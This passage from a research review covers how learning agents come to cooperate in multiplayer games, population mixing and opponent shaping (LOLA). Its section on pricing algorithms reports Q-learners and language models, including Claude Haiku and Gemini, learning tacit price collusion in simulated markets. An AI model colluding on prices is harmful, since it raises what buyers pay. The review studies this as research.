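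A loss of 0.16 is too small to deter the defector in any case, because it saves 0.84 every round by not contributing. Six of the nine others would have to withhold together to make defecting unprofitable. In a pair, one partner can do this alone, because the defector loses 0.80 when its partner withholds and saves only 0.20 by defecting.

Players who want to reciprocate must therefore decide how many of the others have to contribute before they do. If they require everyone to contribute, nobody can free-ride for long, but one mistake stops everyone. If each player fails to contribute by accident in 1% of rounds, a pair goes about 50 rounds between accidents and a group of ten only about 10. This strict rule also depends on the other players following it, which is less likely in a larger group. If half of a population follows the rule and groups form at random, the chance that a player's partner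 in a pair follows it is 1 in 2, while the chance that all nine partners in a group of ten do is about 1 in 500.

A lenient rule lets cooperation continue after accidents, but it also leaves room for free riders. With *r* = 1.6, if seven players out of ten contribute, they earn 1.12 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed, while the three free riders earn 2.12 each. The seven could keep this up by playing grim among themselves, provided *p* is at least 0.875. But every player would rather be one of the three, and the game doesn't determine which players those are. The group then has a bargaining problem like the one in Chicken, as well as the social dilemma.

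In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled reciprocity in groups as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. As Takezawa summarises their result in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, reciprocity could not explain cooperation in that game. Takezawa considers this conclusion premature. Boyd and Richerson's reciprocators used a trigger, so they either cooperated or did not. Takezawa replaced it with a linear response, in which players continuously adjust how much they give in response to the average the others gave, and this one change altered the results significantly. These models concern strategies that spread by evolution, but a learner faces the same choice between a trigger and a graded response.

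### Influence and noise

Reciprocity is one way for a player to make others' payoffs depend on how they treat it. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use what are called zero-determinant strategies to fix its partner's long-run payoff on its own, or to force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) note in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* that tit-for-tat and always defecting are both zero-determinant strategies, and that similar strategies exist for social dilemmas with more players.

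*Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends Press and Dyson's proof to many players and finds that one player has less power to fix or extort the others' payoffs in a group than in a pair, and that this power shrinks as the group grows. This may be because a player's own contribution changes what any other player gets by *r*/*N* per round, which is 0.80 in the pair and 0.16 in the group of ten. To have a larger effect, the player must influence what the rest of the group does.

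*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* attributes the difficulty of reconciling individual and collective interests in large groups to this limited control combined with players' errors. Good strategies do exist, and the paper offers one, but learners must find one by trial and error while the others are doing the same.

A simplified calculation illustrates the problem, though it does not describe any experiment. Suppose each of the other learners contributes with a probability that rises linearly, with slope *s*, with the fraction of its fellow players who contributed in the previous round. If one learner switches from withholding to contributing, that fraction rises by 1/(*N* − 1) for each of the *N* − 1 others. Each one's probability of contributing rises by *s*/(*N* − 1), so together they make *s* more contributions, on average, in the next round. The learner's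 immediate influence on total cooperation is therefore the same in a group of ten as in a pair, but it gains less from that influence in the larger group because it receives only *r*/*N* of each extra contribution.

The response also has echoes, since the extra contributions encourage further ones. If the learner's own behaviour stays fixed, the total over all later rounds is

*s* / (1 − *s*(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1)).

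In a pair, this total is just *s*, because there is no third player to respond to the other player's response. A contributor breaks even at the slope where the total multiplied by *r*/*N* equals the net cost of contributing. With *r* = 1.6, this slope is 0.25 for two players and about 0.93 for ten, if later rounds count as much as the current one. Graded reciprocity can therefore reward cooperation in a group of ten, but only if the others reciprocate almost perfectly.

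The learner also has to notice the others' response. If the others contribute about half the time and choose independently, their total number of contributions varies from round to round with a variance of (*N* − 1)/4. To detect an effect of size *s* at two standard errors, the learner needs about 2(*N* − 1)/*s*² rounds after contributing and the same number after withholding. With *s* = 0.5, it needs 8 rounds of each kind in a pair and 72 in a group of ten. The learner's net loss from the trial contributions rises from 1.6 units to about 60, before counting anything the others give in return.

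Assuming independence understates the difficulty in one way, because other learners change their behaviour over 72 rounds for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Learning-aware agents, which try to influence what others learn, face the same weak signal. Players who track one another's conduct could avoid part of the problem if they can also treat individuals differently outside the group game.

### More situations to learn

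M-Qubed's states are the possible joint actions of the last round, so if each player has two actions, each added player doubles the number of states. With two players, M-Qubed has 4 states and 8 estimates. With ten, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2,048 estimates. Most of the estimates would rest on very little experience, because a given combination of ten actions may seldom recur.

A learner can avoid much of this growth by storing less. Payoffs in the public goods game depend on how many players contributed, not on which ones. If a learner remembers only its own last action and the number of others who contributed, a ten-player game has just 20 possible states. The learner can no longer tell who defected, but it could not have punished that player separately even if it knew.

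Reinforcement learners that use information about their neighbours do cooperate in some public goods games. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let Q-learners base their decisions on the level of cooperation in their neighbourhood. Cooperation emerged more readily among these Q-learners than among players using the Fermi rule, who are more likely to copy another player's strategy the more it earns.

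*Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024) studies Q-learners on a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two players. The learners take account of their own and their co-players' past actions. As the multiplication factor increases, cooperation jumps from none to a medium level, then to a high one. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers further work in which learners cooperate more, for example when the game adds adaptive rewards. In games with optional participation, players who stay out restrain defectors.

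These results count against any general claim that large numbers of learners cannot cooperate. But cooperation on a network does not show that one large group would cooperate, because each learner plays with its neighbours, and a large population can consist of many small, overlapping groups. Crandall's three cooperating copies of M-Qubed did all play in a single group, but with so few players, each still has a visible effect.

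### Price-setting algorithms

Cooperation has also been measured in markets with larger groups of learners. Sellers face a social dilemma too, since each gains by undercutting the others' prices, but all earn more if none does. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without communicating. This cooperation harms buyers, so they benefit when it fails in larger groups.

Much of the research uses a simulated market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study Q-learners. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, extended it from four sellers to ten. In each period, all sellers set their prices at the same time, and a cheaper seller attracts some, but not all, of its rivals' customers. The usual measure of collusion is the profit gain:

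(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what each seller earns at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices jointly to maximise their total profit. A profit gain of 0% means competition and 100% means full collusion.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the payoffs for four sellers. Each earns 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. The same demand formula implies that the best possible price cut raises a seller's profit by about 22% in a market of two and 77% in a market of four. Grim would deter that cut if the discount factor were at least 0.39 with two sellers and 0.56 with four. The Q-learners of 2020 had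 a discount factor of 0.95, so full collusion remained an equilibrium as sellers joined, as it did in the public goods game.

The table shows how much collusion different algorithms reached. A deep Q-network is a Q-learner that stores its estimates in a neural network instead of a table, which lets it apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. The soft actor-critic algorithm in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learns a probability distribution over prices and maximises average profit while maintaining some exploration.

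| Sellers | Q-learning (2020) | Deep Q-network, all prices as input | Deep Q-network, summary of prices as input | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 63% | above 63% | about 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 30% | 57% | about 25% |
| 4 | 56% | below 20% | 36% | lower than with 3 |
| 5 | not tested | below 20% | 27% | not tested |
| 7 or more | not tested | about 0% | below 20%, falling towards 0% | not tested |

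Part of the decline occurs because each seller has more to learn. With 15 possible prices, a Q-learner's table has 3,375 entries for two sellers, about 50,000 for three and more than 750,000 for four. The 2020 experiments kept the exploration schedule the same, so the learners got less experience with each entry as sellers were added. When three Q-learners explored for longer and changed their estimates more slowly, their profit gain rose from 64% to nearly 75%, which recovered about half of the drop from adding the third seller.

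Hettich tested the same idea by giving the algorithm only the average, lowest and highest of the sellers' last prices instead of every price. This nearly doubled the profit gain with three sellers, whereas larger networks and runs five times as long made no significant difference. The summary shows whether someone has undercut the rest and leaves out small fluctuations that don't matter. But collusion still declined as the market grew towards ten sellers, so the form of the input explains only part of the decline.

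Starting values also mattered, as they did for M-Qubed. When Hettich repeated the Q-learning experiment with estimates starting at zero, the profit gain was 67% with two sellers, 30% with three and 27% with four. The 2020 experiments had started from the profits a seller would expect against a rival that set prices at random, and Hettich attributes their higher two-seller result to this. The fall in profit gain after a third seller joins may therefore depend considerably on the starting estimates.

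Another of Hettich's experiments separates the number of sellers from the number of learners. Two deep Q-networks shared the market with a third seller that followed a fixed rule, matching the lowest price of the previous period. The two learners had a profit gain of 73%, well above the 30% for three learners and comparable to the result for two alone. Hettich attributes this to the fixed rule, which, unlike another learner, does not make the environment change unpredictably. The choice of rule probably contributed too, because a seller that matches the lowest price punishes anyone who undercuts, which helps sustain collusion. A third seller that always charged a low price would be a harder test.

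The soft actor-critic results decline more gently, but they show why high prices are weak evidence of cooperation. To test whether sellers had learned to deter undercutting, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* forces one seller to cut its price for one period and lets the others respond. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of sessions with two sellers and 30% with three. In the remaining sessions, a seller could have gained by undercutting but had not learned to. With four sellers, a sizable share of price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods, twice the length of the standard run.

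### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period because they start with general knowledge of markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told copies of one open-source model to maximise long-run profit and varied the number of sellers from two to five.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average periods until prices settled |
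|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | did not settle within 1,000 |

The rise from two sellers to three goes against the general pattern. Part of it may come from measuring prices against the competitive price, which falls when sellers join. In Lee's market, the competitive price is about 1.47 with two sellers and 1.33 with four, so the same price would count as a larger increase in the bigger market. The time needed to settle does not have this problem, and it increases with each step up in the number of sellers. With five sellers, the models' written explanations were mostly about the danger of being undercut.

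Some language models can still cooperate in markets with four sellers. Lee ran four-seller markets with inexpensive models from four companies, set to their lowest reasoning level. Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 had a profit gain of 79%, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model had 24%. Copies of GPT-5 nano gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. These differences between models at the same group size are as large as the differences Hettich found between two sellers and seven.

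### Groups of unlike sellers

A larger group is also more likely to contain different kinds of learner, which can disrupt cooperation even in a pair. Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner that had already trained against another Q-learner. None of the runs settled within 1,000 periods. Prices were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning, compared with 22% for two copies of the language model. A difference in model size reduced prices much less. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger model.

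Some incompatibility between learning algorithms is temporary. When Hettich paired a deep Q-network with an ordinary Q-learner for 100,000 periods, the deep Q-network, which learns faster, undercut the Q-learner and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the Q-learner earned roughly the competitive profit. After a million periods, they colluded about as well as two copies of either algorithm. The Q-learner needed time to learn to punish undercutting, and until it did, the deep Q-network had no incentive to cooperate.

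With three sellers, the effect of an unlike partner depends on how many of the other sellers resemble it. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) had people compete with Q-learners that were trained beforehand and then kept fixed. All sellers offered the same product, and buyers chose the cheapest. When two sellers share the market at the highest price of 4, each earns 120, and a seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180. With three sellers, each seller's profit from sharing the market falls to 80, but undercutting still earns 180.

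In markets with two sellers, one algorithm and one person set prices similar to those of two people, and two algorithms set higher prices. In markets with three sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made the market more competitive. Prices could rise again when algorithms were in the majority, sometimes above those of an all-human market, especially if the people were inexperienced. Werner contrasts the effect of adding one algorithm with an earlier experiment by Normann and Sternberg, in which a single tit-for-tat algorithm made a three-seller market more collusive than an all-human one. A single algorithm can therefore weaken or strengthen cooperation in a group, depending on its strategy.

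Lee's mixed markets support the same conclusion. Besides the four uniform markets, Lee tested every combination of two models with two sellers each, and one market with all four models. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to make a mixed market more collusive than the uniform markets of the models in it. Claude, which opened lower and lowered its prices when its rivals did, tended to make a mixed market less collusive. Two copies of GPT-5 nano were enough to stop any market from settling.

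In the mixed markets, sellers benefited unequally from collusion. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano. Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. A high price works like a contribution to a public good here, because it benefits every seller but the one that sets it loses sales. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts, so its rivals could free-ride with little risk of punishment.

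## Can frequent changes of partner help selfish learners cooperate?

Members of a large population can play in pairs and change partners instead of playing in large groups. A learner may then never again meet the one it has just influenced. In some populations, selfish learners that would mostly defect in fixed pairs learn to cooperate when their partners keep changing, even though changing partners looks like another obstacle to cooperation.

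### A thousand learners in fixed and changing pairs

*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 learners playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, as in Crandall and Goodrich's experiments. Each encounter lasted 10,000 rounds on average. A strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

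After an encounter, both players shifted their probabilities slightly in the direction that would most increase their own payoff against the partner's current strategy, a method called gradient ascent. The learning rate, which sets the size of the shift, was 0.001 for everyone. The players were naive learners, meaning they ignored how their behaviour affected what others learned.

McAvoy and colleagues compared two ways of pairing 1,000 learners, running each 100 times. In one, the 500 pairs stayed together throughout. In the other, a random draw formed new pairs after every learning step. In the fixed pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, because only a few pairs learned to cooperate. In the mixing population, the average payoff also fell at first, but then rose unevenly to 3, by which time all 1,000 learners were cooperating.

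The starting strategies in these runs came from a distribution that favours probabilities near 0 and 1. With a uniform distribution, the mixing population still did far better than the fixed pairs, but it took about a million learning steps to approach full cooperation, ten times as many as before. Mixing also helped learners that tried small random changes and kept those that raised their payoff, although some of these runs fell short of the maximum.

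A few extra partners may not be enough. When McAvoy and colleagues divided the learners into separate groups and re-paired them only within their group, groups slightly larger than two did not reliably reach the best outcome. They found no simple threshold for the group size needed, which seemed to depend on the payoffs.

The benefit also depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, −1, 9 and 0, players do best by taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 4. Fixed pairs mostly defected here too, while large mixing groups learned to take turns. With payoffs of 4, 0, 5 and 3, neither arrangement reliably reached the maximum. In a version of Battle of the Sexes, fixed pairs did better. The two players had to choose different actions, and each pair could settle who would get the higher payoff. A learner that kept changing partners had to settle this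 again with partners that had learned other habits.

### When cooperating more pays

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simpler version of the game. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by a larger amount *b*. In most of the paper's simulations, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, so each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

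A strategy here consists only of *p*, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and *q*, the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. A player with a high *q* is forgiving. The difference *r* = *p* − *q* measures reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that always defects or always cooperates.

Suppose a learner cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds. Its partner, with its own *q* and *r*, then cooperates in a fraction *q* + *rx* of them. The learner's average payoff is

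*b*(*q* + *rx*) − *cx* = *bq* + (*br* − *c*)*x*.

The learner therefore gains by cooperating more only if *br* is greater than *c*. For example, *br* − *c* is +0.4 when the partner's reciprocity is 0.9, but −0.3 when it is 0.2, in which case the learner gains by cooperating less. The learner's own strategy affects how strongly it responds, but not the direction of its response.

This makes cooperation unlikely in a fixed pair. If *p* and *q* start at uniformly random values, *r* exceeds 0.5 for one learner in eight, so both learners start above 0.5 in only one pair in 64. If only one does, its partner has a reason to cooperate more, but the reciprocator has a reason to cooperate less. As the reciprocator learns to exploit its partner, it can stop reciprocating enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner.

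In a population, a learner follows the average of such pulls over all its partners. Strong reciprocators count for more in this average, especially if the learner is also a reciprocator, because each responds to the other's responses. Suppose nobody forgives defection and each partner has a reciprocity of either 0.9 or 0.2. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, an unconditional defector is pulled towards cooperation only if at least about 32% of its partners are strong reciprocators. For a learner that is itself a strong reciprocator, about 2.5% is enough. A small minority of strong reciprocators can therefore keep one another cooperating in a population where other learners are pulled towards defection.

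### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that started with random strategies. At each learning step, every learner played all the others, and then all of them updated at the same time by following the exact average pull. Every learning rate was 0.2 in one population, while the rates in the other ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average.

The learners with equal rates ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. Those with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. This earned them close to 0.5 each, the payoff for full cooperation.

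In both populations, forgiveness collapsed first. Reciprocity averages zero among random strategies, so every learner initially gains by lowering both *p* and *q*. Fast learners soon defect almost unconditionally. When learners whose *p* and *q* are still falling meet these defectors, *q* matters in almost every round, but *p* hardly matters because the defectors rarely cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 to allow for small errors, so against a population of defectors at the lower limit, *q* falls 999 times as fast as *p*.

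A slow learner that started with a high *p* has changed only a little by the time most others defect. After that it loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its *p*, so it plays something close to tit-for-tat. When all learners have the same rate, they move toward defection together while both probabilities are still falling, and none reaches this stage with such a high *p*. The equal-rate population had the higher average *p* at this stage, but the varied population, despite having more outright defectors, had the few strong reciprocators it needed.

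The reciprocators then gain by cooperating with one another. As their *p* rises, the rest of the population also begins to gain by cooperating. Forgiveness recovers until reciprocity has fallen to *c*/*b*, which is 0.5 here. At that point *br* − *c* is zero and no learner gains by changing its strategy. All learners had reached the highest possible *p* by step 5,800, but forgiveness was still drifting slowly at step 25,000.

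Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the learning rates after everyone had stopped forgiving. The population that started with varied rates still became cooperative when they gave it equal and sufficiently low rates. The population that started with equal rates still reliably ended in defection when they gave it varied rates. Variation in learning rates therefore matters mainly during the collapse, when it determines who still reciprocates at the end, and it cannot restore reciprocity once the population has lost it.

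### What Wolfe and Plotkin proved

Wolfe and Plotkin proved that one condition guarantees defection in a population that has lost all forgiveness, and that another suggests cooperation. Both results hold for any mixture of learning rates.

The condition for cooperation is that an unconditional defector would gain by raising its *p*. Every other learner would then gain at least as much, and each increase makes the next more worthwhile. If forgiveness stayed at its minimum, the whole population would reach tit-for-tat. The condition for defection is stricter, because the average pull must remain negative even if each strong reciprocator is given the greatest weight it could have for any learner. In the example with reciprocities of 0.9 and 0.2, defection is certain if fewer than about 0.5% of learners are strong reciprocators, and the condition for cooperation holds above about 32%. Between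 these figures, the theorem doesn't determine the outcome.

Both simulated populations entered this stage in the undecided range. The equal-rate population met the condition for certain defection by step 1,900. The varied population had not met the condition for cooperation when its learners began to forgive again. The theorem therefore explains why reciprocity can reinforce itself, but the evidence that the varied population reached generous tit-for-tat comes from simulation.

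Wolfe and Plotkin also proved that, among populations whose learners all have the highest possible *p*, generous tit-for-tat is the only strategy at which forgiveness stops changing. They proved too that if all learners have the same learning rate, and it is not too large, they can never return to this strategy after making the same small move that lowers their reciprocity below *c*/*b*. They then displaced random fractions of a population of 250 by random small amounts, 500 times for each kind of population. The populations with varied learning rates always recovered full reciprocity, while no learner in the equal-rate populations did.

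### The effects of population size and noise

A larger population makes the outcome more predictable, but not always more cooperative. Wolfe and Plotkin compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, with 25 populations for each combination of benefit, cost and spread of learning rates. Under the same conditions, some populations of 10 cooperated and others defected, but in populations of 1,000 the conditions almost completely determined the result. This is probably because large random populations always start with about the same proportion of reciprocators, while a small one may have unusually many or few.

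Cooperation became more frequent as the benefit *b* rose relative to the cost *c*. A wider spread of learning rates allowed populations to cooperate at lower ratios of *b* to *c*, but at some ratios no amount of variation was enough.

When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each strategy update, the population also ended up near generous tit-for-tat, even with equal learning rates. This is probably because *p* has very little effect on payoffs once nearly everyone defects, so random changes can raise some learners' *p* without much selfish learning to push it back down.

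Noise did not help isolated pairs cooperate. Of 1,000 pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, while the rest stayed near full cooperation. The comparison with populations is not exact, because the pairs had at most a tenth of the noise and a learning rate of 0.02. But the result fits the explanation, since both players in a pair need to become reciprocators at about the same time. In a population, a learner that becomes a reciprocator by chance can benefit from any others that already exist.

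### Why equal learning rates led to different results

McAvoy and colleagues' 1,000 learners cooperated when re-paired at random, even though they all had the same learning rate, while Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate learners defected. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to how the learners met. In McAvoy and colleagues' study, each learner responded to one random partner at a time, so two learners with the same strategy soon developed different ones because they met different partners. In Wolfe and Plotkin's study, learners with the same strategy and learning rate always stayed identical, because they all followed the exact average over the whole population. Random encounters act much like the noise that led Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population to cooperate.

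This may not be the whole explanation. McAvoy and colleagues also modelled an infinite population in which all learners learn at the same rate and strategies change only according to the average pull. That population also cooperated, even though the model has no randomness from individual encounters.

The payoffs may account for part of the difference. In a game with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the reciprocity needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on how much the players already cooperate. When both nearly always defect, a player gains by cooperating slightly more if the partner's reciprocity is above 1/4, compared with 1/2 in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. The lower threshold makes defection easier to escape, although it rises to 2/3 as the players approach full cooperation.

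The infinite population also started with more extreme strategies, which placed more learners near tit-for-tat. The earlier result did not require this, because the 1,000 learners also did well from a uniform start. The studies used different learning step sizes too, 0.001 in one and 0.2 in the other. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Partners change, but encounters are long

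The learners in both studies change partners after few learning steps but many rounds. An encounter lasts 10,000 rounds on average in the first study, and Wolfe and Plotkin calculate payoffs for a game that never ends, so a partner has time to reward cooperation and punish defection. The learners also know exactly, or can test, how a change in their strategy would affect their payoff against that partner. Strangers who meet for a single round have none of these advantages.

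*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies learners that cannot reciprocate, because each has a single probability of cooperating, whatever its partner did before. After a fixed number of rounds, each learner adjusts this probability towards the action that has led to higher rewards. The paper proves that, on average, such a population converges to complete defection both when partners always stay together and when they always separate after one round. In either case, cooperating lowers a learner's own reward and does nothing to make its later partners more cooperative.

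Changing partners can help these learners if they leave only when someone defects. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, a pair stays together if both cooperated, and otherwise the learner gets a new random partner. Cooperating then gives it a better chance of keeping a cooperative partner. Russell and colleagues found that when each learner plays two rounds before updating, cooperation increases if

*b* × (variance of the cooperation probabilities) > 2*c*.

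Here *b* is what a player gains when its partner cooperates, and *c* is what it loses by cooperating. If all learners are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and no partner is more worth keeping than another. The condition is easier to meet when the series of rounds is longer. As in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, cooperation depends on differences among the learners, but here it comes from choosing when to leave a partner rather than from reciprocity.

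### Does selfish learning survive competition?

So far every learner has tried to maximise its own payoff. A population might instead contain learners with different aims, and the more successful learners might spread. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) compared selfish learners with learners that aim for both efficiency and fairness.

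Both kinds try small random changes to their strategy. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner has two possible aims, and at each step it chooses one at random. It either accepts a change that raises the two players' total payoff or accepts one that makes their payoffs more equal. The larger the current difference *d* between their payoffs, the less likely it is to aim for the total. The probability is

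exp(−*d*²/2σ²),

where σ is its tolerance for inequality. In the game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, σ was 0.1. If the payoffs are equal, the learner always tries to raise the total. If they differ by 0.1, it does so 61% of the time, and if they differ by 0.3, only about 1% of the time.

The table gives the share of simulated pairs that reached an approximately efficient outcome, meaning one with about the highest possible total payoff.

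| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fairness-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns is worst | 3% | 20% |
| Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 5, 1, 4 and 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Chicken, when mutual swerving is best | 25% | 98% |
| Battle of the Sexes | over 99% | over 99% |

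One fairness-minded learner can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Their payoffs are equal at first, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total by sometimes cooperating. If the selfish learner exploits this, their payoffs diverge, and the fairness-minded learner adjusts its strategy to reduce the difference. Together, these two aims move it towards cooperating more when its partner does. Once it reciprocates strongly enough, the selfish learner also gains by cooperating.

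Neither aim is enough alone. Learners that aimed only for fairness often ended up with equal but low payoffs, while those that aimed only for a high total payoff usually let selfish partners exploit them.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two ways of learning compete. A way of learning becomes more common if its payoff after a fixed number of learning steps is above the population average. In the first prisoner's dilemma in the table, selfish learning wins with fewer than about 20 steps, because exploiting a partner quickly raises a learner's payoff. With somewhat more steps, whichever way is common enough at the start wins. With more than about 60 steps, fairness-minded learning takes over even if only one learner in a thousand starts with it.

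This happens even though a selfish learner never earns less than a fairness-minded partner in their encounter, because success depends on earnings across the whole population. Selfish learners earn little from one another. When they are common, a rare fairness-minded learner earns more overall than they do, because it draws its selfish partners into cooperation.

Selfish learning can survive where it already produces efficient outcomes. In Battle of the Sexes, two selfish learners nearly always reach the highest total payoff, though only 32% of pairs divide it fairly. The competition depends on average payoffs, not on how pairs divide them, so fairness brings no advantage. The result is similar in Chicken when taking turns is best.

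A population whose members keep changing partners could be another such case. McAvoy and colleagues calculated all the payoffs for this competition from fixed pairs, in which selfish learners usually fail to cooperate. If selfish learners reached full cooperation by changing partners, as the 1,000 learners in the other study did, a fairness-minded learner would add little in the long run. Neither study included a population in which both kinds of learner changed partners while learning, so the competition has not been tested under the conditions most favourable to selfish learning.

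People do not always learn selfishly either. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. A generous program and an extortionate one gave people the same financial incentive to cooperate, so selfish learners would have learned to cooperate equally with both. However, people who cooperated with the extortionate program earned much less than it did. Cooperation with the generous program rose from 31.3% in the first three rounds to 85.4% in the last three, while cooperation with the extortionate program hardly changed, ending at 33.3%.

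Competition might also remove the noise in learning that can help a population cooperate. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) let learners differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. A highly sensitive learner almost always switches to a better action, while an insensitive one switches largely at random. In most one-round prisoner's dilemmas, the more sensitive learner defects more often and earns more than its partner. Selection therefore favours ever greater sensitivity, and the average payoff falls.

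In other games, noisy learning can last. A noisy player in Chicken sometimes abandons the outcome that favours its partner, and a more sensitive partner may respond by giving way. In some Stag Hunt games, the population split into a noisy group and a sensitive one, and average payoffs eventually rose. When Couto and colleagues let players choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting in a repeated game, sensitivity could rise without limit or settle at a moderate level, or the population could split, depending on how much the players valued future rounds. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners kept the same learning rates for life, so their simulations did not test whether selection would preserve the slow learners that cooperation depended on.

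## Does anticipating how others learn still work in groups and mixed populations?

Most of the learners that came to cooperate in large populations were naive, so any useful effect they had on what others learned was accidental. A learning-aware agent estimates how its behaviour will change what its partner learns, then chooses the behaviour that should earn it the most reward once the partner has learned. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two sides share some interests. Opponent shaping can lead two selfish learners to cooperate, but nearly all the work on it concerns two-player games.

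### How LOLA looks one step ahead

Opponent shaping began with LOLA, the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed for selfish learners in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two players' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, and let V₁ and V₂ be the returns they can expect. A naive learner changes its strategy by

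δ ∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁V₁ is the slope of its return with respect to each number in θ₁, and δ is the step size. This step treats the partner's strategy as fixed.

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and maximises the return it would get after that step. If the partner's step is small, the LOLA agent changes its strategy by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

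In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much each change in the partner's strategy would help or hurt the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's strategy would alter the direction of the partner's learning. The term is therefore positive for changes in the agent's strategy that lead the partner to learn something that benefits the agent.

A simplified calculation shows how this can produce reciprocity. In a pair that plays the public goods game with *r* = 1.6, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.20 and raises its partner's by 0.80. Suppose the partner contributes in a fraction *x* of rounds, and the agent's probability of contributing is higher by *s* after the partner has contributed. Each unit of *s* lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2*x* per round, so a naive learner reduces *s*.

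But *s* also determines what the partner gains from each contribution, 0.8*s* − 0.2, which is the slope the partner follows. Each unit of *s* adds 0.8 to that slope, and each extra contribution from the partner is worth 0.8 to an agent whose *s* is still zero, so LOLA's added term is 0.8 × 0.8 × η = 0.64η. If this exceeds 0.2*x*, the agent increases *s*, and once *s* passes 0.25 the partner gains by contributing.

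Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from games they had played, the LOLA average fell to −1.17. LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament against several older learning algorithms.

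These LOLA agents needed access to their partner's strategy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the strategy from the partner's moves, but it cooperated less reliably in a more complex game. The assumption that the partner is naive is harder to remove. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

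### Treating a series of games as one problem

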